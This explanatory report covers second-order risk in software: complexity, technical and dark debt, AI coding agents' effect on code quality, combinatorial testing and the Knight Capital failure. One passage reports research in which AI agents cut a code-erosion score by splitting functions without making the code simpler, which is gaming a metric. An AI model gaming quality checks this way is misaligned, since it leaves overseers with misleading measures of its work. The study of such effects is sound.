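# Second-order risks from system complexity and from the limits of what computers can represent

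## What second-order risk means in computer systems

Second-order risk in a computer system comes from how people have built up, simplified, monitored and measured the system, rather than from one faulty part. The safeguards they added can also create it. The phrase is a working label with no settled technical definition. Accident investigators and software engineers have each described parts of the idea, usually under other names.

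In an invented example, one branch of a small pharmacy chain runs a stock program that counts the boxes of each medicine, orders more from the wholesaler when a count falls below a set level, prints warnings for the staff and keeps a list of customers' orders. For one brand of insulin, the reorder level is ten boxes. On a Monday morning the program shows twelve boxes and no customer waiting, but the refrigerator holds none that the pharmacy can sell, and a customer has gone home without insulin.

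Eight of the twelve boxes of insulin are in another town. Years ago the program had no way to record a loan to another branch, so the staff invented a shelf, number 99, and moved lent boxes there on the screen. This worked while the person doing the ordering knew what shelf 99 meant. Then the software company added automatic reordering, which adds up all the shelves and so counts lent boxes as stock. The other four boxes are in the refrigerator, crushed. The program has no status for damaged boxes, only "in stock", "sold" and "returned", so the pharmacist left them "in stock". The week before, the wholesaler had announced that this insulin would soon run short, but the warning was on line 214 of a list of 300 notices, nearly all about discontinued or seasonal goods. The assistant could not fill the customer's order but closed it anyway, meaning to open a new one later, because head office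 judges the staff on "orders closed" per day.

No single part of this is broken. The addition is correct, the warning was true and came in time, and the assistant did what the target rewards.

### Failure without a broken part

Suppose instead that a disk had corrupted the insulin record, or that a programmer had typed a plus sign for a minus. Repairing the fault would solve the problem. This is first-order risk, in which a part fails and an investigator can identify the fault.

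Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes nearly the same distinction in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, which for a component is set by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even when they include behaviour that harms the larger system. She separates component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, which can happen even when no component fails. The type of accident determines which repairs are worth making. A better disk or more careful testing of the addition would not have helped the pharmacy.

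Car makers have a standard based on a similar division. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise because a specification is incomplete or because a function performs too poorly for the situation. It excludes faults covered by the ISO 26262 series of standards. The hazards it covers only partly match second-order risk, because some come from a single part with a weakness an engineer can identify, such as a sensor that performs poorly in fog.

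The distinction between first-order and second-order faults is less firm than these definitions suggest. Peter Ladkin, in a report on classifying the components of complex systems, observes that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. If shelf 99 and the reordering feature are treated as two parts, each works but the pair does not, whereas if they are treated as one "stock-counting part", that part is wrong. After a failure, an analyst can also nearly always name a design decision that somebody should have made differently. So the distinction is best read as a claim about searching for faults, namely that checking each part against its own requirements finds first-order faults but misses second-order ones.

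### Other meanings of the phrase

Several authors use "second-order risk" differently. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) calls a risk first-order if it stems directly from choices made in designing and building the system, and second-order if it stems from the consequences of those choices once the system interacts with the real world. Under this scheme, the missing category for crushed boxes would be a first-order risk and the customer's lack of insulin a second-order one. Tan et al. like the scheme because it lets practitioners rule out a second-order risk when the system lacks the first-order risk behind it. Practitioners can't do this when the danger comes from a combination of parts that each pass inspection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also uses the term for knock-on effects, but on a larger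 scale. If automation causes mass unemployment, for example, the political instability that follows is the second-order risk.

Second-order risk is closely related to emergent behaviour, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components, because it arises through their interaction. Second-order risk often takes this form, but not always. Part of the pharmacy's problem is that its list of three statuses needs a fourth, and that flaw would exist even in a program with hardly any interactions.

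Second-order risk is most likely to be confused with second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is 70% confident that the chance of rain is 30%, written P[P(rain) = 0.3] = 0.7. More generally, the survey *Uncertainty measures* (2021) describes a second-order probability Q(P) as the probability that the "true" probability of something is P. Judea Pearl and Henry Kyburg argued that ordinary probability is enough, which is easiest to see for a single decision. If the forecaster gives the remaining 30% of confidence to a 60% chance of rain, the overall chance of rain is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39, and that number is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella.

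The Technium's *Second Order Risk*, a short essay about covid-19, conflates second-order risk with second-order uncertainty. It calls dangers with known statistics, such as car accidents, "first order risk" and dangers whose odds nobody yet knows "second order". In the pharmacy, a manager who cannot tell whether the chance of running out of insulin this month is 2% or 20% has second-order uncertainty. The second-order risk is shelf 99 and the rest of the arrangement, and it would exist even if the manager knew the odds exactly. In practice the two tend to occur together, because few people keep statistics on combinations that have never gone wrong.

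### Program, specification and intention

A program is a set of instructions that a computer follows step by step. A specification states what the result should be but not how to reach it. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith illustrates the difference with milk deliveries. The specification is "one delivery at each store by the shortest total route", and the program would be the list of turns and stops.

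Both rely on a domain model, the program's simplified description of the world, made up of categories, records and assumptions. The pharmacy's domain model contains shelves, boxes and three statuses. (This report uses "AI model" only for a trained machine-learning system.) A domain model has to leave things out, because a description that kept every detail would be useless for calculation. Smith counts warehouse inventories among the easier domains to describe, since their objects and properties are comparatively clear and regular. The pharmacy is therefore a mild case, yet its domain model had no way to record a crushed box.

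Intention is what the responsible people wanted, whether or not they managed to write it down. Smith uses simple arithmetic to show how far a specification can differ from intention. In his example, the specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes a program, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the author had wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself and forgot to say so. Requiring that neither A nor B equal 1 would still allow −1 and −14. On his account, what computer scientists call a proof of correctness shows that two descriptions agree with each other, but doesn't check either against the author's wishes or the outside world.

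A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, "orders closed" can stand in for customers getting their medicine. An optimiser is anything that searches the available actions for the one that scores best on some measure, whether it is an algorithm, a company or an assistant with a daily target. Sometimes an optimiser satisfies the letter of a specification but misses its intention. Researchers call this specification gaming.

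### Complexity and coupling

The number of dependencies in a system, meaning places where one part's behaviour affects another's, is a better guide to how hard the system is to maintain than the number of parts. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten parts allow 45 pairs and twenty allow 190. Doubling the number of parts therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict, not counting conflicts among three parts. Most of those pairs never interact in practice, but someone has to know which ones do.

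Definitions of complexity vary. Homay (2025), in *Complexity and Coupling*, reports that ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the joint international vocabulary for software engineering, ties complexity to the difficulty of understanding a system with many components or interactions. Homay rejects this and follows the engineer Nam P. Suh, who defines complexity as the uncertainty in achieving what a system is supposed to achieve. If P is the probability of meeting a requirement, the measure is I = −log₂ P. A requirement that the system always meets scores zero bits, one it meets half the time scores one bit, and one it never meets scores infinity. By this measure, a tiny program with a very tight deadline may be more complex than a huge program that always meets its requirements, which has zero complexity.

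Suh's measure is exact, but it defines a complex system as one that is likely to miss its requirements, so complexity in this sense can't explain why a system misses them. From here on, "complexity" means dependencies among parts, a plainer sense that keeps cause and effect separate.

Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one part of a system affects another. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which each part is closely linked to many others, so a disturbance spreads fast. A loosely coupled system has slack and can absorb the same disturbance.

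Parts of a system can be coupled without a visible connection. Homay showed more than 100 software engineers two kitchen faucets, one with separate hot and cold knobs and one with a single modern control, and asked which design was coupled. More than 80% called the two-knob faucet uncoupled. Their answer was defensible by the usual software definition, since a plumber can replace either knob without touching the other. But each knob changes both the flow and the temperature, which a user wants to set separately. Similarly, a Shelf 99 entry helps people remember where lent boxes are but interferes with reordering in time, even though the habit of using the shelf appears nowhere in the code.

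### Accidental and essential complexity

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) gives the classic reason to doubt that complexity is just waste and that a tidier program would be a safe one. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, borrowed two terms from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in what the software has to do, and lie in the interlocking data, relationships and functions that make it up. Accidental difficulties, which have nothing to do with mishaps, arise in producing software but are not inherent in it. Having to program in terms of bits and registers was an accidental difficulty. High-level languages removed much of it by letting programmers write in terms closer to the problem, and Brooks says that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

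If accidental work takes up a share a of all effort, removing it can multiply productivity by at most 1/(1 − a). If a is one half, productivity can at most double. A tenfold gain requires a to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much of the work was still accidental.

In the pharmacy, shelf 99 is accidental complexity, and a programmer could replace it with a proper record of loans in an afternoon or two. Expiry dates, prescription rules and the claim formats that each insurer demands are essential complexity. Brooks grants that much of this complexity is arbitrary, because it comes from institutions that different people designed at different times, but redesigning the software alone can't remove it. An insurer could simplify its forms, so what counts as essential depends partly on whose decisions one takes as given. Homay objects more broadly that Brooks took complexity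 to be irreducible because he looked for it in the structure of software, when he should have asked how certain the software is to meet its requirements. The objection is fair against anyone who uses Brooks to excuse a bad design, but it doesn't refute his practical warning that a description which leaves out the complexity of software often leaves out its essence. For example, a stock program that ignored expiry dates would be simpler, but it would let the pharmacy sell expired insulin.

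### How the four mechanisms connect

All four of the pharmacy's troubles involve gaps, places where the program's records and rules don't match the world or what people wanted. Simplification creates gaps, as happened when the crushed boxes had to be recorded under one of three statuses. Complexity multiplies them, because each new feature relies on records that older habits have already made inaccurate. Overload then hides them, since someone facing 300 warnings will probably miss the one that would have sent a colleague to look in the refrigerator. Proxy metrics reward people for improving the records without fixing the problem, so closing the unfilled order improved the assistant's figures and removed the last visible sign that anything was wrong. In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, the physicist James Crutchfield (2009) makes a related argument about financial markets and power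 grids. He argues that systems grow fragile as their parts come to depend on one another in new patterns, and that this fragility stays hidden because it comes from the pattern rather than any single part. He offers this as a premise supported by historical cases, such as the 1987 stock market crash, and admits that more structured systems are more fragile only under certain technical conditions. Software engineers use the term "dark debt" for vulnerability of this kind that nobody can recognise until a failure reveals it. The pharmacy's combination of errors is small enough to check by hand. Wrongly counting only the eight lent boxes or only the four crushed ones would have left the program's total below ten and triggered an order, but counting both brought the total to twelve.

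## How software accumulates complexity

Users ask for changes to a program, and each change that programmers make leaves the next programmer with more to understand. In a 1980 paper, Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described this process in a set of "laws of software evolution". One, the law of continuing change, holds that a program used in the real world must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Another, the law of increasing complexity, holds that such a program grows more complex as it changes, unless someone works to prevent it.

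Lehman intended his laws of software evolution for programs that are part of some human activity, such as managing a pharmacy's stock. Unlike a program that computes square roots, whose specification never changes, a stock program is never finished, partly because installing it changes the work it supports. Once the pharmacy's staff have automatic reordering, they stop counting boxes by hand, and then they want the program to catch the mistakes that hand counts used to catch.

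The laws are generalisations from the histories of large systems, and the word "unless" makes the law of increasing complexity hard to refute. If a program gets simpler, the law's defenders can reply that somebody must have done the necessary work. The law is more useful as a prediction of what happens by default. Complexity grows by default because of how programmers handle new requests. They can redesign the program to fit a request, or add a special case in one place. The special case is usually less work at the time, but any later redesign will have to preserve it, along with every special case before it. Each special case therefore makes redesigning harder, which makes programmers more likely to add another at the next request.

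### Debt and interest

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared this to borrowing money. As *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) retells the metaphor, a team that ships code that is not quite right takes on technical debt. The principal is the clean-up work that the team put off, and the interest is the extra effort that the mess adds to every later change.

Taking a shortcut is often sensible. Suppose a proper record of loans between branches would take a programmer one eight-hour day, while shelf 99 takes no time to set up. If shelf 99 adds ten minutes to each later change to the stock program, the pharmacy can make 48 changes before the shortcut has taken more time than it saved. If the pharmacy might switch to another program before then, the shortcut is the better choice.

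That calculation assumes the interest is constant, but it rarely is. Shelf 99 caused almost no trouble until automatic reordering arrived, which the staff could not have foreseen when they invented the shelf. They also couldn't fix the problem themselves, since only the software company could change the program. The interest seems to be high across the industry. The *CodeHealth* study cites a 2019 finding that developers waste an average of 23% of their time on technical debt.

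### Debt that the code does not show

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor to AI models that made predictions inside larger products. They argued that such systems carry all the usual debt of software plus a kind that is harder to detect, because it lies in the data and in the links between systems. The paper reports engineers' experience without measurements, but people still use its vocabulary.

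Its best-known idea is entanglement, which the paper sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". An AI model learns the weights for all its inputs together, so a change to one input can make the weights on the others wrong. Even correcting an error in the data can make predictions worse. Suppose the pharmacy chain trains an AI model to predict demand from sales reports that miss a fifth of all sales. When true sales are 100 boxes, the reports show 80, so the model learns to multiply by 1.25. If someone then fixes the reports so that they show 100, the model still multiplies by 1.25 and predicts 125, and the chain orders a quarter too much.

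Undeclared consumers make such changes riskier. Someone at head office might notice the demand forecasts in a log file and start using them to plan staff hours, without telling the people who maintain the model. The maintainers would then unknowingly change the staff rota whenever they changed the forecasts. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden tight coupling and expect engineers to create it whenever nothing stops them, because engineers under a deadline will use the most convenient signal. They suggest barriers such as access restrictions.

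A live system can also shape its own data. If the model predicts no demand for a medicine, the pharmacy stops stocking it and sells none, so the sales data appear to confirm the prediction. This is a direct feedback loop. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world, as when one chooses which products a web page shows and another chooses the reviews beside them. The systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's trading model can change prices, which can change how a rival's model behaves.

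Leftover code paths are the most ordinary of these mechanisms. To try out an idea with little work, programmers add a switch to the live program that turns the new behaviour on or off, and they often leave it there when the trial ends. Each switch is little trouble on its own, but ten switches with two settings each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

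### Agentic debt and cognitive debt

In 2015 a typical AI model produced a number, and other software decided what to do with it. An AI agent itself plans a series of steps, calls other programs and changes records. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) defines "agentic technical debt" as the liability that builds up when a team patches together an agent's prompts, memory, tools and rules faster than it can validate them.

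One of their examples closely resembles the special cases that pile up in ordinary code. A team adds an instruction to an agent's prompt, such as "be polite", then another about refunds and another about the output format, until nobody can safely edit the prompt. In another example, which one author observed at an insurer, separate agents for car, home and life policies worked one after the other. The design was logical, but every handover added delay and another place to fail, and a change to one agent could mean checking the whole chain again. Debt can also grow while the team does nothing, because the supplier may update the underlying AI model, and a prompt that used to work may then behave differently.

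Hydari and colleagues separate this debt from what they call the stochastic tax. An agent can respond differently to identical inputs, so its owners have to keep paying to check on it, even if it is well designed. Debt is a stock that accumulates, while the tax is a flow of running costs. Hydari and colleagues calculate the tax by adding up what a workflow spends in a given period on evaluation, monitoring, retries, escalation to people, revalidation, delays, text processing and security, then dividing by the number of transactions it completes. A workflow that spends $3,000 in a month and completes 2,000 transactions has a tax of $1.50 per transaction. Managers can use this figure to see that the burden is rising, but not to work out how much of it they could remove, because the total includes both the extra retries and escalations caused by debt and the checks that even a well-designed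 agent would need.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, worries more about people's understanding of software than about its code. She uses the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up when a team works so fast that its members no longer know what the program should do, how it does it or how they could change it. This can happen even when the code is readable. Storey draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that a program is both its source code and a theory in the minds of its developers.

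Storey's main example is a team of students building a product in one of her courses. By week seven or eight, they could not make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

Some readers replied that this is just poor engineering, which good specifications and reviews would prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI has changed the incentives because when new structure takes almost no effort to produce, a program can change faster than a team can understand the changes. One student team is weak evidence of how common the problem is, and she lists how to measure cognitive debt as an open question.

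### What happened to projects that adopted AI agents

AI coding agents let a team add code much faster, so their adoption offers a way to test whether complexity builds up faster when code changes faster. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. They estimated Cursor's effect using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the adopting projects and subtracts the change expected over the same months based on the other projects. This method assumes that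 the two groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor.

After projects adopted Cursor, their code complexity rose by about 41%, and warnings from a program that checks code for likely problems rose by 30%. Both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months. He et al. estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds by about 64%. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so technical debt can explain only part of the slowdown. They suspect that many developers also grew frustrated with the tool and used it less.

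Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, found a much smaller effect. They identified 1,888 projects that had adopted an agent such as Cursor or Claude Code, and based their main analysis on the 603 with a genuine record from before adoption. They measured complexity in two ways. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, a named block of code that does one job. A function with no branches scores 1, and each yes-or-no decision adds 1. Cognitive complexity is meant to reflect how hard the code is to follow, and adds more for decisions nested inside other decisions. Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python code, a quarter of the earlier estimate, and cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3 to 4% across all languages.

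Much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured. He and colleagues measured the total complexity of a codebase. If a project has 100 functions that each score 5 and adds 30 more like them, that total rises by 30% but the average stays the same. Their main model does adjust for lines of code, but they also fitted a second model that tracks size, speed and complexity together from month to month. In the second model, growth in size accounts for most of the rise in complexity, and Cursor itself adds only about 9%. This is close to the 11% that Xu and colleagues found, but the measures differ enough that the match could be a coincidence.

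Several other differences could matter too. The 11% covers only Python, while almost half of the Cursor projects were written mainly in TypeScript. Xu and colleagues also required a real record from before adoption, which excluded more than two thirds of the adopters they had found. This requirement rules out very young projects, which may grow quickly with or without an agent. The statistical method matters as well. When He and colleagues tried another standard estimator, which handles each month's adopters separately, the effect on complexity was −4%, indistinguishable from zero. They think the monthly groups were too small for this method, but advise caution about all their results on code quality.

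The smaller figure better indicates whether agents write more tangled functions, but the total also matters for second-order risk. Going from 100 functions to 130 raises the number of possible pairs by 69%, from 4,950 to 8,385, however simple each function is.

Other evidence is mixed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found large gains in speed only where an agent was the first visible AI tool in a project. Complexity rose by about 39% whether or not the agent came first. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the agent-first projects in those data by whether the team had stored written instructions for its AI tools alongside the code. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without instructions and by 27% in projects with them. The authors acknowledge that careful teams may simply be more likely to write instructions and to keep their code simple.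 *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no decline in code quality.

### Erosion under repeated extension

Studies of real projects can't isolate what an agent does to its own code, because people edit that code too. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without human edits. An agent writes a program from a specification, then builds on its own code as the specification is extended, over three to eight rounds called checkpoints. It keeps its code but not its memory of earlier conversations. One task starts with a tool that searches Python files, and later rounds add other languages. An agent that designed every part of the tool around Python will have to rewrite much of it.

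The benchmark's measure of erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a mass,

mass = CC × √SLOC,

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its number of source lines. The square root dampens the effect of length, so a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is the mass of all functions with CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For an invented stock program with three functions, the calculation looks like this:

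| Function | CC | SLOC | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a label | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Check an expiry date | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Reorder stock | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only the reordering function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 96 / (12 + 25 + 96) = 96/133, or about 0.72. Suppose the same function had a CC of 8 and 36 lines before someone added four special cases. Erosion would then have been zero, because no function was above 10. The cutoff makes the measure change abruptly in a program this small, though less so in one with hundreds of functions.

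Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 AI models on 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. No model solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, as the model gave each new option its own nearly identical branches. Erosion also rose over the histories of 53% of 473 Python projects on GitHub, but its average level was half that of the models' code. That nearly half of the projects avoided a rise is consistent with Lehman's law, which says that complexity grows unless people work to maintain or reduce it.

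Asking for better code helped at the start. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered erosion by 34% to 58% on three models, but the code generally kept deteriorating at about the same rate, except for GPT 5.4's, which improved from the first checkpoint to the last. Prompts about quality also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average and somewhat reduced the share of checkpoints that the models fully solved.

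The paper tested no Google models, and the newest it included were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, now appear on a leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark. Their average erosion ranges from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.49 for GPT 5.5 in the paper, though GPT-6 Astra writes much less redundant code than GPT 5.5 did. These averages do not show how fast the code deteriorates, but they give no sign that newer models have stopped concentrating complexity in a few large functions.

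### Can AI models repay the debt?

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that if an AI model can read a whole codebase and rework it in days, technical debt might become so easy to remove that it hardly matters. For decades, programmers considered it a classic mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch. The newsletter argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting, and points to recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Bun and GitHub (about 800,000 lines of code in GitHub's case).

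Good evidence emerged in late 2026 that AI can reduce some kinds of technical debt on a large scale. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), a system at Uber that uses AI agents removed more than 16,000 obsolete switches and over a million lines of code, with human reviewers checking the changes. Sculley and colleagues were worried about leftover code paths like these.

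Agents can also avoid much of the erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested four newer but smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. After each round of changes, they gave the model a short report naming every function with a CC above 6. On SlopCodeBench, these reports removed nearly all the erosion and kept it low at every checkpoint. The finding that prompts don't slow the decline therefore seems to apply to instructions given once, but not to measurements the agent receives as it works.

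But an agent can lower erosion without making the code simpler. In the invented stock program, it could split the reordering function into two with CCs of 6 and 7. Erosion would fall from 0.72 to zero, although the program would still make the same eleven decisions. When Chapados and colleagues merged such single-use functions back together, the three models that had improved most on SlopCodeBench kept at most 18% of their improvement. The splitting still had some value, since most of the large reductions they checked by hand had divided the code into sensible, testable pieces, and total branching on SlopCodeBench also fell somewhat. Yet the simpler code did not pass detectably more hidden tests. Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks end too soon for good structure to help.

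*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result from an experiment that added sixty rules to two differently designed versions of a program. Prompts and an AI reviewer changed where the complexity ended up, but no intervention left a program less complex than it was at the start. Brooks would have expected this, because sixty new rules add essential complexity.

Technical debt also seems to create extra work for AI models, as it does for people. The *CodeHealth* study found, in an exploratory analysis, that agents took more turns and read more text when they reviewed unhealthy code, but didn't make more comments. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports that tests which start from human-written code overstate how well agents do when they have to build on their own code.

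The objection is therefore strongest for debt visible in the code, which may well become a minor problem if it is easy to fix. It is weaker for undeclared consumers, whose programs may sit in another department's files, and for the reasons behind old decisions, which perhaps nobody wrote down. It hardly applies to dark debt, which nobody can recognise until something fails. An AI model that read every line of the pharmacy's stock program would find a list of shelves and an instruction to add up their stock, both correct. To learn that the boxes on shelf 99 were in another town, it would have to ask the staff, and it would first need a reason to suspect that shelf.

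## How sound parts combine into failures

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow began to study accidents that no single failure could explain. His book *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that were planned and then forgotten. Perrow gives the example of a tanker that grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi and happened to tear its hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up, ran past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engines affected each other only because they were close together, and the crew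 had no way of knowing that a slight jolt had connected them. Such interactions are rare even in complex systems, where most interactions are planned and visible.

How tightly a system is coupled determines how much time people have to respond. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack. Designers have to provide any buffers and substitutes in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. The pharmacy is fairly loosely coupled, since a pharmacist who finds the refrigerator empty can phone another branch.

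When a system has both properties, its operators face disturbances they don't understand and have no time to work out. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He also doubts that extra safety devices help much, because each one adds parts that can interact.

*Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that the two properties don't produce accidents on their own. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident more fully as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Perrow excludes the Fukushima disaster because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Excluding such cases makes the theory hard to test, since investigators can nearly always find something that managers should have done.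 Dulac and colleagues also note that Perrow focuses on failures, which leaves out accidents like the pharmacy's, where every part works as intended. That omission matters for software, which doesn't wear out.

### Dark debt

In March 2017, about twenty members of the SNAFUcatchers consortium, from Ohio State University and companies including Etsy and IBM, met in New York to compare three incidents that had nearly caused outages. Their report, STELLA, calls the kind of vulnerability behind all three "dark debt", a term one participant suggested by analogy with dark matter.

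Engineers setting up a single test server found that the version of Apache, a common web server program, in their software repository did not work with a new application. They changed the setup instructions to fetch the newest version. Several hundred working servers followed the same instructions, which an automatic process checked every ten minutes, so those servers began to install the new version, and it failed to start. The change and the automatic updating were each reasonable on their own, but the engineers had wrongly believed that installing one server could not affect the others.

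SNAFUcatchers contrast dark debt with technical debt, which programmers knowingly take on and can remove by restructuring the code. Dark debt causes failures instead of slowing development, and nobody can find it by examining parts one at a time because it lies in the interactions between them.

Dark debt can also have no effect at first. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* describes a website whose engineers made its backups run between two data centres instead of within each one. The change did no harm for several days because the backups ran only weekly. When they next ran, they filled a link that also carried the site's other traffic. The engineers took about an hour to connect the resulting slowdown with the change.

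SNAFUcatchers say that companies had already used good design, review and testing to build the systems that failed. This is good evidence that ordinary precautions are not enough to prevent such failures, but it doesn't show that better ones would fail too.

### How many settings a failure needs

A system with ten on/off settings has 45 pairs of settings and 1,024 possible configurations. A system with a hundred has 4,950 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion configurations per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

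A hundred on/off settings have too many combinations to test them all, but if every failure depends on at most two settings, ten tests are enough. In the first test, every setting is off. Each setting is on in exactly five of the other nine tests, with a different group of five for each setting. There are 126 ways to choose five tests from nine, which is enough for a hundred settings. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because two groups of five can't fit into nine tests without overlapping. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because their groups are the same size but not identical. So the ten tests cover all four combinations of every pair.

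The number of conditions that real failures need is therefore important, and researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to count them. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, which is two conditions. They brought together data on several kinds of software:

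- For medical devices that manufacturers had recalled over 15 years, 109 reports gave enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of these flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions.
- In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.
- In 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, the pattern was similar.

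This means thorough testing takes far fewer tests. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ configurations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs. One tool could cover every combination for any two inputs with 180 tests.

The evidence is incomplete because only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to use. If investigators write vaguer reports about failures they can't easily reproduce, the missing cases may be the more complex ones. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found signs that faults in train-control software involve more settings, so testing every combination of four settings might not be enough. Kuhn and colleagues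 also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on timing or the order of events.

The studies weaken the argument that accidents are inevitable because there are too many combinations for anyone to check. But a tester still has to know which conditions to vary and what the right result would be. The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 required only one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. The pharmacy's missed order required two. A tester who tried every pair of the program's settings would not have found the problem, because the program has no setting for "crushed" and its total would have looked correct.

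### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The trading firm Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how the router came to send millions of unwanted orders. It records what Knight did but gives few of its reasons, so the assumptions below are inferences.

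| When | What Knight did | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers | Code that nobody uses does no harm | The router could still run it |
| 2005 | Moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg | Only code in use needs testing | Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely |
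| July 2012 | Wrote a new function and reused the flag, or on/off marker, that had once activated Power Peg | The new code will have replaced Power Peg by the time anyone uses the flag | The flag would still start Power Peg wherever the old code remained |
| From 27 July 2012 | Copied the new code to seven of eight servers, with no second technician to check | The technician has copied it to all of them | The eighth server still had Power Peg |

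From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as filled, but that information never reached the router.

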